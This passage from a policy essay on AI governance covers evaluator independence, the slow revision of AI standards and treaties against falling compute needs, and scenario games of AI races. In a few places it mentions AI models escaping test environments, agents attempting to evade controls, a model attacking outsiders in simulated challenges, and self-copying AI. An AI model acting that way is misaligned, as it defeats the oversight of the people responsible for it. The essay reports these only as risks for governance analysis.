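One reply is that few people outside the industry know enough to evaluate a frontier model. A commenter on the online essay *why ai evaluation regimes are bad* notes that experts also move between banks and financial regulators, and suggests criticising evaluators' decisions instead of their associations. By that test, METR has a reasonable defence, since it reported serious gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and told readers how much evidence Anthropic had withheld. Bak-Coleman argues that public trust depends on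 institutional structure, however honest the people are.

The same commenter considers evaluators' fear of losing access a much better criticism, and the two sides largely agree on it. An evaluator may report its findings honestly and still avoid making requests that would annoy the company. Disclosure rules do little about this, because there may be no conflict to disclose. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends standard contracts that prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and the companies they audit. It also calls for urgent work on payment models that would make auditors less dependent on those companies, and proposes a body to oversee auditors. A government could go further by assigning evaluators and making access a condition of selling the model.

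### Why no study has linked scores to catastrophe

No study has yet shown that AI companies with better compliance scores carry a lower risk of catastrophe. Such catastrophes haven't happened, and there are very few companies to compare.

Suppose that six companies with low compliance scores each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and six with high scores each have half that chance. Compliance would be very valuable, but researchers would struggle to detect the difference. The twelve companies together would cause an expected 0.009 catastrophes a year, so there is a 91 per cent chance that researchers would see none in ten years. The first would take 111 years on average. Levine and colleagues could detect a 9.4 per cent change in injuries because they had 818 workplaces and injuries were common.

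Researchers could study less serious incidents, such as a model escaping its test environment, but the companies that look hardest will find the most. A company that monitors every training run might report 20 incidents while one that monitors none reports zero, so the raw figures could make the more careful company look more dangerous.

Capability also distorts the comparison, because companies with the most detailed frameworks tend to build the most powerful models. A high score could therefore accompany a high risk without causing it. A company's score is also weak evidence about any particular model. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulated challenges, Anthropic's Mythos 5 often attacked outsiders, while its Opus 5.5 never did.

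A randomized trial could test whether inspections reduce warning signs. Evaluators could inspect a randomly chosen half of a large developer's internal AI agents and training jobs, then monitor all of them in the same way for six months and count attempts to evade controls. If there were fewer attempts in the inspected half, the inspections would probably be the reason. Researchers would still need separate evidence that fewer attempts mean a lower risk of catastrophe.

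## Timelines: how fast agreed standards can be revised

Evidence that one kind of inspection works better than another is useful only if the parties can change the standard in time to act on it. Dated records show how long standards bodies and treaty conferences have taken to agree on a text. Most of these records cover first editions, so they may overstate how long a revision would take, because a committee revising a standard already has its members, definitions and most of the text.

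### The stages of an ISO standard

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a network of national standards bodies, takes a document through six stages. The periods in the table come from a Standards Norway training course, *Opplæringstrinn II*, and the periods for the enquiry and approval ballots match ISO's own stage codes.

| Stage | What happens | Time for voting |
|---|---|---|
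| Proposal | Members decide whether to start | 12 weeks (a revision needs only a committee resolution) |
| Preparation | A working group of experts writes a draft | None |
| Committee | The full committee comments on the draft | 8 weeks by default (12 or 16 are possible), but the committee can skip this stage |
| Enquiry | All national members comment and vote | 8 weeks for translation, then 12 for the ballot |
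| Approval | Members vote yes or no on the final text | 8 weeks, but ISO skips this vote by default |
| Publication | ISO issues the standard | None |

Revising a standard can take up to 36 months on the default path and as little as nine on the shortest. Once members have accepted a proposal, translation and voting take 36 weeks by default, or up to 44 if the committee chooses its longest ballot. Even without these steps, the default path could take more than two years, because most of the time is spent getting experts to agree on a text.

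No single country can block an ISO standard. ISO approves a draft at the enquiry stage if two-thirds of the committee's participating members vote for it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. After publication, members review the standard at least every five years and may decide to leave it unchanged.

### Europe's late standards for the AI Act

In May 2023, the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards supporting the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the deadline was April 2025. The two bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025.

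CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes the shortcuts the two bodies took that October. A small group of experts already active on the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If the enquiry went well, the bodies would skip the formal vote and the committee would leave any comments for the next version. They were therefore prepared to publish standards with known flaws and correct them later.

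The first standard, EN 18286, still went through a formal vote, which closed on 11 June 2026 according to iTeh's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication on 30 July, 38 months after the Commission's request, although European Parliament Research gives October as the date. The standard had not entered the enquiry stage by late October 2025, so drafting took about 29 of the 38 months. It covers a company's quality management procedures, not how its AI systems behave. The other standards were still in development in October 2026.

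The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that after a standard is published, the Commission checks whether it accurately reflects the act and, if it does, lists it in the EU's Official Journal. Companies that follow the standard are presumed to comply with the act only after it is listed.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites the late standards as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties. Duties for uses such as recruitment moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of these duties would have applied. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the act too demanding and complains that the postponement only gave the EU more time.

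None of these standards is for frontier models. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested one for general-purpose models. If it requested one in January 2027 and the work took as long as EN 18286, the standard would appear in March 2030. Meanwhile, developers have the EU's Code of Practice, which experts drafted in about nine months, from September 2024 to July 2025. The code is weaker in law because following it does not create a presumption of compliance.

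### Twenty months and thirteen years

The network of government institutes now called NAAIMES began in November 2024. It took its current name after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, when Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The network set out points of agreement in February 2026 in AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, and completed its first guidance in July.

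So the network took 20 months from its founding to produce a first, non-binding document. It also ran three joint testing exercises in that time, and the guidance came only five months after the February statement, so drafting did not take the full 20 months. The guidance leaves out AI agents, even though members had already jointly tested them in July 2025.

The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons were far slower. In November 2013, the member countries of a convention on conventional weapons agreed to discuss machines that select and attack targets without human intervention. They agreed to start drafting rules thirteen years later, on 21 November 2026, The Science Diplomat reported. Experts have two years to produce a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding.

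These talks are a poor guide to how long a technical revision takes, because the countries disagreed about whether to have rules at all. They are more relevant to an AI agreement that the leading military powers would have to join. Russia has resisted binding rules on autonomous weapons, and the United States proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement.

### How far the technology moves in the meantime

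Under the earlier formula for compute thresholds, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, or r^T over T years. The table applies the formula to the dated records.

| Process | Time | Fall in compute needed, r = 3 | Fall in compute needed, r = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | 9 months | 2.3-fold | 5.6-fold |
| NAAIMES, founding to first guidance | 20 months | 6.2-fold | 46-fold |
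| ISO standard, default path | 36 months | 27-fold | 1,000-fold |
| EN 18286, request to publication | 38 months | 32-fold | 1,500-fold |

Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP when a committee begins a three-year project to set a compute threshold. If the compute required falls by a factor of r = 3 each year, the capability will take about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the time the committee publishes, which is below the EU's threshold. At r = 10, it will take 10²³ FLOP.

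The threshold becomes more outdated after publication. If the committee settles it a year before publication, reviews it five years after publication and then takes three years to revise it, the threshold will be nine years old when its replacement arrives. At r = 3, the compute requirement will have fallen almost 20,000-fold by then. Nobody knows whether efficiency can keep improving at that rate for nine years, but even a much slower rate would leave the threshold badly out of date.

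Much of what a standard contains doesn't become outdated this way. A requirement to keep logs or to name the person responsible for a model is as useful after three years as on the first day. EN 18286 consists largely of such requirements, and the NAAIMES guidance sets no threshold, so for these two documents the table shows how much the field may have changed, not how wrong the documents became. It would make sense to put a standard's numbers in an annex that the parties can change without reopening the rest of the text.

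The parties could also allow for the delay by starting with a threshold 27 times lower or writing in an automatic annual cut. Both approaches depend on a good estimate of r. If the parties plan for r = 3 and the true value is 10, the threshold will be 37 times too high after three years. If they overestimate r, examiners will spend their time on harmless models.

### What slows revision

The countries in the autonomous weapons talks decide by consensus, so any one of them can stop a proposal. If 30 countries must all agree to a change and each independently has a 95 per cent chance of accepting it, the change has a 21 per cent chance of passing. Under a two-thirds rule, it would almost certainly pass. The UN General Assembly, which votes by majority, backed further work on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3 in December 2024, but its resolutions don't bind governments.

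ISO doesn't require unanimity and still allows three years, so unanimity can't be the whole explanation. Adam Leon Smith, a specialist in AI standards, attributes the European delay to the work's complexity, the standards bodies' limited resources and the need for agreement within an unusually large and diverse committee. Parts of the AI Act were also new, so the experts had no existing international standard to copy for those parts. A revision would avoid some of that work, unless the technology had changed so much that the committee had to start again.

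Companies that have paid to follow one version of a standard have reason to oppose the next. When ISO revised its main quality management standard in 2015, certified companies had three years to switch to the new edition, on top of the time ISO had spent writing it. Under the EU regulation of July 2026, a company that puts a high-risk system on the market before the new duties apply can keep selling the same model without meeting them, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. This exemption is fair to companies that planned around the old rules, but it keeps older designs on sale and gives companies a reason not to alter them.

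Laws that cite a standard often add another delay. An American federal agency can write only a specific edition of a standard into its rules, and a later edition has no effect until the agency acts again. The US Food and Drug Administration's latest quality rules for medical device makers took effect in February 2026 and cite an ISO standard from 2016. Fixing the edition makes sense because otherwise a private committee could change the law without any public authority agreeing.

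Finally, governments may keep a rule they know is outdated because they fear what else would change if they reopened it. The EU's recent experience suggests this fear is reasonable. The regulation that postponed the high-risk duties also banned AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent, and exempted machinery from most of the act. A government that wanted only a later deadline also had to negotiate over the rest. In a treaty between rivals, a country that proposed a lower compute threshold might have to offer something unrelated in return, such as looser export controls.

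NAAIMES faced few of these obstacles because it had no earlier edition that companies had invested in or laws had cited, and no previous bargain to protect. It still took 20 months, so faster voting rules would remove only part of the delay.

### Three faster procedures

Some laws and treaties let the parties change technical details without repeating the full process by which they made the agreement.

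| Procedure | Who decides | How long it has taken | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated act, for the EU's compute threshold | The European Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | No completed example for the threshold as of April 2026; objections can take up to six months | Elected lawmakers can only veto the change |
| Adjustment under the Montreal Protocol | Two-thirds of the countries voting, including majorities of both developing and developed countries | 8 months in 1990–91, 10 months in 1992–93 | An outvoted country must comply without ratifying the change |
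| Tacit acceptance in shipping | Two-thirds of the governments voting, unless enough governments later object | Under 19 months for the 2002 security rules | Silence counts as consent |

The AI Act, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, requires the Commission to amend the compute threshold when necessary to keep up with developments such as better algorithms. The Commission consults national experts and then adopts a delegated act. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend this period by another three months.

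The Commission has had this power since August 2024. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. Two months later, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one. By contrast, the EU passed the regulation postponing the high-risk duties in less than eight months, from the Commission's proposal in November 2025 to July 2026, using its ordinary procedure, which is supposed to be slower. Lawmakers faced a deadline in that case and companies wanted the change, and without such pressure a fast procedure doesn't help much.

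EU law allows delegated acts to change only "non-essential" parts of a law. Moving the threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP would change which companies are presumed to have the act's strictest duties for general-purpose models, even though the threshold may look like a technical detail. The European Parliament can block the change or withdraw the Commission's power to make it, but no parliament could do the same to an international body with that power over a treaty.

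The Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty of 1987, originally required developed countries to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by the late 1990s. As scientists found more severe ozone loss, the parties agreed in 1990 to end that use by 2000 and in 1992 to end it by 1996. They made both changes by adjustment, which binds every party about six months after formal notice, without national ratification. If consensus fails, a two-thirds vote can pass an adjustment. The parties have always reached consensus on adjustments, but the possibility of a vote may discourage a lone country from holding out.

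Adjustments apply only to chemicals already on the protocol's list. Manufacturers replaced CFCs partly with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. To limit HFCs, the parties needed a formal amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. They agreed on one in 2016, it entered into force in 2019, and the United States ratified it in 2022.

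An AI treaty with the same design could lower its compute threshold by adjustment within a year. But if developers moved from pretraining to reinforcement learning, a change that no compute threshold fully captures, the parties would need a slower amendment to adopt a better measure. Negotiators could reduce this problem by listing several measures in the original text, including some without limits, so that the parties could later set those limits by adjustment.

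Courts may also resist rules that a country's own lawmakers never approved. In 2006, an American appeals court declined to treat a later decision by the Montreal parties, on exemptions for a pesticide, as enforceable law. The judges thought this would raise constitutional doubts about giving legislative power to an international body. The case did not concern an adjustment, but it suggests how an AI company might challenge a lower threshold.

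Governments have amended shipping safety rules under both a slow and a fast procedure. Under the 1960 convention on safety at sea, an amendment took effect only after two-thirds of the member governments had formally accepted it. None of the amendments adopted between 1966 and 1973 reached that total. Under the 1974 convention, an amendment to most technical rules takes effect on a set date unless objections come from more than a third of the governments, or from governments whose fleets make up at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments used this procedure to adopt new security rules for ships and ports in December 2002, and the rules took effect in July 2004.

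Tacit acceptance is hardest on small governments, since a ministry with two maritime specialists may have to apply a rule that nobody there had time to read. A government that objects in time can opt out of the new rule, though its ships may still have to comply when they visit foreign ports. Opting out would do more damage to an AI agreement than to a maritime one. If 50 countries accepted a lower threshold and the United States and China objected, the new rule would not cover most frontier developers.

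Even these procedures may be too slow. In the eight months that the first Montreal adjustment took, the compute needed for a given capability would halve at r = 3 and fall almost fivefold at r = 10.

### What slowness protects

A long process gives people time to find mistakes. For example, comparing Llama 3.1 405B with DeepSeek-V3 implied an implausibly high r of about 350. A body that could change a threshold in a month might have cut it by a factor of 100 on that evidence and brought hundreds of ordinary models under the rule. A public enquiry gives someone a chance to object that one of the two models was inefficient.

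Delay also makes rules predictable. The International Maritime Organization's procedure for amending the 1974 convention worked, but shipowners and regulators struggled to keep up with frequent revisions. Since 2016, its member governments have therefore normally let changes take effect only once every four years, with a faster route for urgent cases.

It is less clear whether faster revision makes capture more likely, where an industry gains control of the body that writes its rules. A small drafting group is easier to dominate than a large committee, so the European shortcuts of October 2025 carried some risk, even though every draft still went to public enquiry. But a slow process also favours companies, which can pay an expert to attend meetings for three years when a charity usually cannot. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in January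 2025 that more than half of the members it had identified on the European AI standards committee came from companies or consultancies. A European Ombudsman document says a complainant questioned the Commission that month about the committee's transparency and mix of experts. The committee had by then been working on the Commission's request for well over a year, and the slow pace had not produced a balanced membership.

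A fast procedure can weaken a standard as easily as strengthen it. If a two-thirds vote can lower a compute threshold in eight months, a different two-thirds can raise it just as quickly after a change of governments or a successful lobbying campaign. An agreement could allow a quick vote to tighten a limit but require a full enquiry to relax it. A mistaken reduction in the threshold would then burden companies for longer, so they would probably want each quick reduction to expire after a year or two unless the parties confirmed it.

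## Scenario exercises: how cooperation could still end badly

A fast procedure for changing a standard is useful only if governments notice that the standard has failed and still want to act. Nobody can yet observe whether they would do so for frontier AI, so researchers use role-playing games and written scenarios.

### Forty-three games of Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about a race to build advanced AI. Two teams usually play governments, such as those of the United States and China, and two play technology companies. Each turn represents two years. A team chooses up to two policy actions, which can be almost anything, and divides its research effort among projects on a chart of possible technologies. It can keep either choice secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, partly by rolling dice. If a team deploys the most advanced kind of AI in the game,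 another roll normally determines whether that AI is safe.

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws lessons from 43 games that three facilitators ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Few games produced an agreement to slow AI down or develop it jointly. When one did, the facilitator secretly asked each party whether it would comply or cheat, and indicated how easy cheating would be given the parties' efforts on verification. Usually at least one party with a large research programme cheated. Deals that players rushed near the end also tended to fail. The best results came when players recognised the problem early, built up trust over several turns and then agreed on rigorous verification.

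In some games, governments took strong action on safety early and then moved on to other goals. In almost every game, the facilitator offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI a chance to wait because of safety concerns. No team took it, though many players knew a lot about AI risk. Real leaders might be more careful, because players know the game is about to end and nobody will get hurt. Even so, the result suggests a warning may not be enough to stop a government or company when a rival is close behind.

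Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe no game in which the parties kept an agreement that failed to measure the danger. In their nearest example, the Microsoft team cheated, signing a treaty that restricted research and continuing the research in secret. Under the rules, a party could only comply or cheat, and the roll at the end stood for both weak global governance and unsolved safety problems, so a treaty that measured the wrong thing would have looked to the players like an unlucky roll.

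A modified game could separate these causes. When the parties sign, the facilitator could secretly draw a card that determines whether the agreed test detects the danger, then watch whether any player looks for evidence that the test misses it.

Some of the game's lessons follow from its design. The facilitators helped write the rules, and they deliberately made companies race ahead unless governments acted early, so the usual lag in government policy isn't surprising. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. Most players came through networks already interested in AI risk. The cheating is more informative because players chose it, although they were responding to victory conditions set by the designers.

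### Plan A and the hidden chips

Written scenarios can follow an agreement in more detail than a game that lasts a few hours. In July 2026, the forecasting group AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, also known as Plan A, a long scenario intended as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the scenario, explains how the deal works. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, trace the existing ones and move them to data centres that each side can audit. They set a ceiling on AI capability and raise it at the same rate in both countries. In the mid-2030s they pause once AI systems are about as capable as the best human experts, and use these systems to work out how to make superintelligence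 safe.

AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips. It also calculates that a government hiding the other 1.5 per cent would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage from them.

This margin depends on how fast algorithms improve. A developer with 1.5 per cent of the chips needs methods about 67 times as efficient to do what once took all of them. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, reaching that efficiency takes roughly log 67 / log r years.

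| r | Time until 1.5% of the chips are enough | Time if the dangerous model needs only a tenth of the expected compute |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 years | Already enough after 10 months |
| 3 | 3.8 years | 1.7 years |
| 1.5 | 10.4 years | 4.7 years |

In this simple calculation, a ten-year margin requires r to be about 1.5, which is below the published estimates. The project's own model is more elaborate, and Plan A includes measures to slow algorithmic progress. But the last column shows why McCandlish's disclosure about the training compute of Anthropic's models matters for such plans. If planners overestimate by a factor of ten how much compute a dangerous model needs, they lose about two years of safety at r = 3 and nearly six at r = 1.5, so the loss grows as the agreement does more to slow algorithmic progress.

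In the online discussion of AI Futures Project's announcement of the scenario, one commenter predicted that researchers would probably publish an algorithm that makes AI superhuman on modest hardware, which would make limits on giant data centres useless. The commenter wanted researchers to need security clearances and to face penalties for spreading advances. A member of the project replied that such secrecy would make it harder for the public to assess AI risks, but was open to stricter rules if there was enough political support.

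Another participant thought secrecy would also undermine verification. If only the American and Chinese governments had an extremely efficient algorithm, each could run it without the other's knowledge, so verification would fail to reassure either of them. A third thought the breakthrough unlikely because about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on scale, but past progress is weak evidence about a method nobody has discovered yet.

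Plan A could go wrong even if inspectors found every chip. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* points out that the deal pauses software progress from about 2030 while the world's stock of compute keeps growing, roughly 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If the deal then collapsed, developers could resume the race with about 10,000 times as much compute as when they paused, and AI could improve itself much faster than it would have without a deal. SALT I similarly limited launchers while warheads accumulated.

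Such a collapse is easy to imagine. Astral Codex Ten notes that Russia and the United States let their last nuclear arms treaty expire in 2026, and that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. One participant in the online discussion proposed restricting the supply of chips instead and letting algorithms improve, and thought this might gain 15 to 30 years. That would avoid a huge stock of compute, but a hidden programme would benefit from the better algorithms.

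AI Futures Project, the team behind Plan A, has published a set of proposals for American regulation. *How to pace the US frontier* calls several of its own options "imperfect proxies" for lowering risk. One option would require companies to use at least 70 per cent of their compute to serve customers and 25 per cent for safety research that they publish. The project expects most of the resulting delay to come while AI is relatively weak, when extra time is least valuable.

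The project would prefer to limit risk directly. Outside assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government would cap it. Its example is a cap of about 1 per cent a month, which the project admits is enormously high. This would avoid relying on a proxy for risk, but no assessor can measure such a probability. Companies would press the assessors for lower estimates, and a government could use the process to punish a company it disliked. An international version would also need rival countries to trust the same assessors.

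### Steps that are hard to reverse

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to try. It takes the kind of agreement Scher and colleagues drafted and identifies 15 developments that could make it unworkable.

| How hard it is to reverse | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Better algorithms; new methods, including inference scaling; training a catastrophically dangerous model; releasing one; releasing AI that can survive and copy itself without human help |
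| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production; training spread over many small sites; failed restrictions on research; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change |
| Reversible | Evasion of chip monitoring; the influence of AI companies; states refusing inspections; weak enforcement |

Most of the reversible developments are political, while all of the ones that are almost impossible to reverse are technical. For example, a government can admit inspectors a year after turning them away, but it can't make the world's researchers forget a better algorithm.

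Training a catastrophically dangerous model is central to the map, and Barnett lists eight other developments that could lead directly to it. Catastrophically dangerous models include those that could help build a dangerous successor. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a handful of chips can run it afterwards. Training leaves copies on many machines, and the weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. No known method lets a country prove to a rival that it has deleted every copy.

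Some errors in a standard are much more damaging than others. Suppose an agreed test misses a dangerous ability and the parties take three years to correct it. If the developer has kept the model on its own secure computers, it can still withdraw the model. If it has published the weights, the new test will protect people only from later models. An agreement could therefore require stronger evidence for publishing weights than for offering limited access through the developer's own service.

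Barnett doubts that governments will recognise a point of no return in advance. Nobody knows, for example, how many untracked chips would be too many, or how to tell whether a model is good enough at AI research to produce a dangerous successor. The paper therefore recommends acting early, starting with measures it describes as fairly cheap, such as tracking chips and keeping their production concentrated in a few places.

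That advice reflects the question Barnett chose. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which also produced the draft agreement, and the paper treats the ability to halt AI as worth preserving. A critic could draw a similar map of how governments might restrict AI too much. It would also include outcomes that are hard to reverse, such as an international agency that outlasts the danger or the deaths of patients waiting for a treatment.

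### What the writers bring to the story

Scenario writers have to choose early on how fast AI progresses, and that choice largely determines whether a standard that is slow to change fails. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, describes one future in which AI doesn't rapidly transform the economy and private investors stop funding huge new training facilities. A committee that needs three years to revise a standard might keep up in that world, but it would be far too late if AI took over AI research within a year or two.

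Scenario writers also choose how sensibly people behave. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told Lawfare that Plan A is deliberately a bit optimistic and assumes the US government does what the project recommends. China in the scenario tries to gain an advantage where it has reason to. The scenario is therefore a better test of whether the deal could survive Chinese cheating than of whether it could survive American neglect.

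Scenarios with similar plots may not be independent evidence either. CFG consulted outside experts and was in informal contact with people working on other scenarios, including AI 2027, an earlier one by the AI Futures Project. This probably helped CFG catch mistakes, but assumptions could also have passed from one scenario to another.

In *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further research, Larsen (2026) argues that a plan is more likely to contain hidden difficulties or contradictions if nobody has worked through it concretely, and wants people to write competing scenarios for other plans. The stockpile of compute in Plan A supports this argument, since the critics needed dates and quantities to show how large it would become. But detail also makes a story more convincing, even though each extra event it requires makes the whole story less likely.

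### A chain of five events

Multiplying probabilities illustrates that second effect. In this scenario, major powers agree on a standard, its measure misses a danger, official approval makes people less vigilant, nobody acts on the warnings, and serious harm follows. The table gives an invented probability and range for each event over ten years, assuming all the events above it have happened.

| Event | Probability | Range | Chance of the whole chain across that range |
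|---|---|---|---|
| Major powers agree on a standard | 30% | 10–60% | 0.4–2.5% |
| Its measure misses a danger | 50% | 20–80% | 0.5–2.0% |
| Approval reduces vigilance | 60% | 30–90% | 0.6–1.9% |
| Nobody acts on the warnings | 70% | 40–90% | 0.7–1.6% |
| Serious harm follows | 20% | 2–50% | 0.1–3.2% |

The chance of the whole chain is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.2, or about 1.3 per cent. Doubling any one of the probabilities would double the result, so the event with the widest range matters most. Here that is the last event, which can change the result 25-fold. There is also least evidence about this event, because nobody has seen an AI catastrophe.

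A low figure for this chain doesn't mean that the agreement is safe or worthwhile. Judging that requires a comparison with what would happen without it. Suppose the same danger exists without an agreement, but people ignore the warnings 40 per cent of the time rather than 70 per cent, because no official approval has made them complacent. If ignored warnings again lead to serious harm 20 per cent of the time, and acting on a warning always prevents it, the chance of harm is 0.4 × 0.2, or 8 per cent.

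| What happens if the powers agree | Calculation | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| The measure catches the danger and governments stop it | 0.5 × 0 | 0% |
| The measure misses it, but people stay vigilant | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.2 | 1.6% |
| The measure misses it and people become less vigilant | 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.2 | 4.2% |
| Total | | 5.8% |

On these numbers the agreement reduces the chance of serious harm from 8 to 5.8 per cent, even though its measure fails half the time and usually makes people careless when it fails. If the powers became twice as likely to agree, the overall chance of harm would fall from 7.3 to 6.7 per cent, even though the chance of the five-event chain would double to 2.5 per cent. The chance of the chain alone is therefore a misleading guide to whether agreement increases the danger.

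The last event matters most for the size of the risk but not for the decision to sign, because it affects both sides of the comparison equally. The decision depends more on how often the measure misses the danger. If it does so more than 69 per cent of the time, the agreement does more harm than good. Changing either the loss of vigilance or the response to warnings within the table's ranges would not reverse the result.

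The calculation assumes that governments always stop a danger once the measure has caught it, which favours the agreement. In Intelligence Rising, no team delayed its most advanced AI over safety concerns. If governments stopped the danger only half the time, and otherwise faced the original 8 per cent risk, the total risk under the agreement would rise to 7.8 per cent and nearly all of its benefit would disappear. The agreement's benefit may therefore depend as much on what the parties promise to do after a failed test as on the quality of the test.

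The exercise may also underestimate the risk without an agreement, because companies and governments in an open race might ignore warnings more than 40 per cent of the time. If they ignored them 60 per cent of the time, the chance of harm without an agreement would be 12 per cent, and even a standard that governments enforced only half the time would look worthwhile.

Both totals leave out other routes to disaster, including the collapse that worries Forethought. Suppose an agreement has a 20 per cent chance of collapsing after a large build-up of compute, and a collapse brings a 25 per cent chance of serious harm. If the risk is otherwise 5.8 per cent, the total is 0.8 × 5.8 + 0.2 × 25, or 9.6 per cent. That is higher than the 8 per cent risk without an agreement, and more than half of it comes from the collapse, which the five-step chain does not include.
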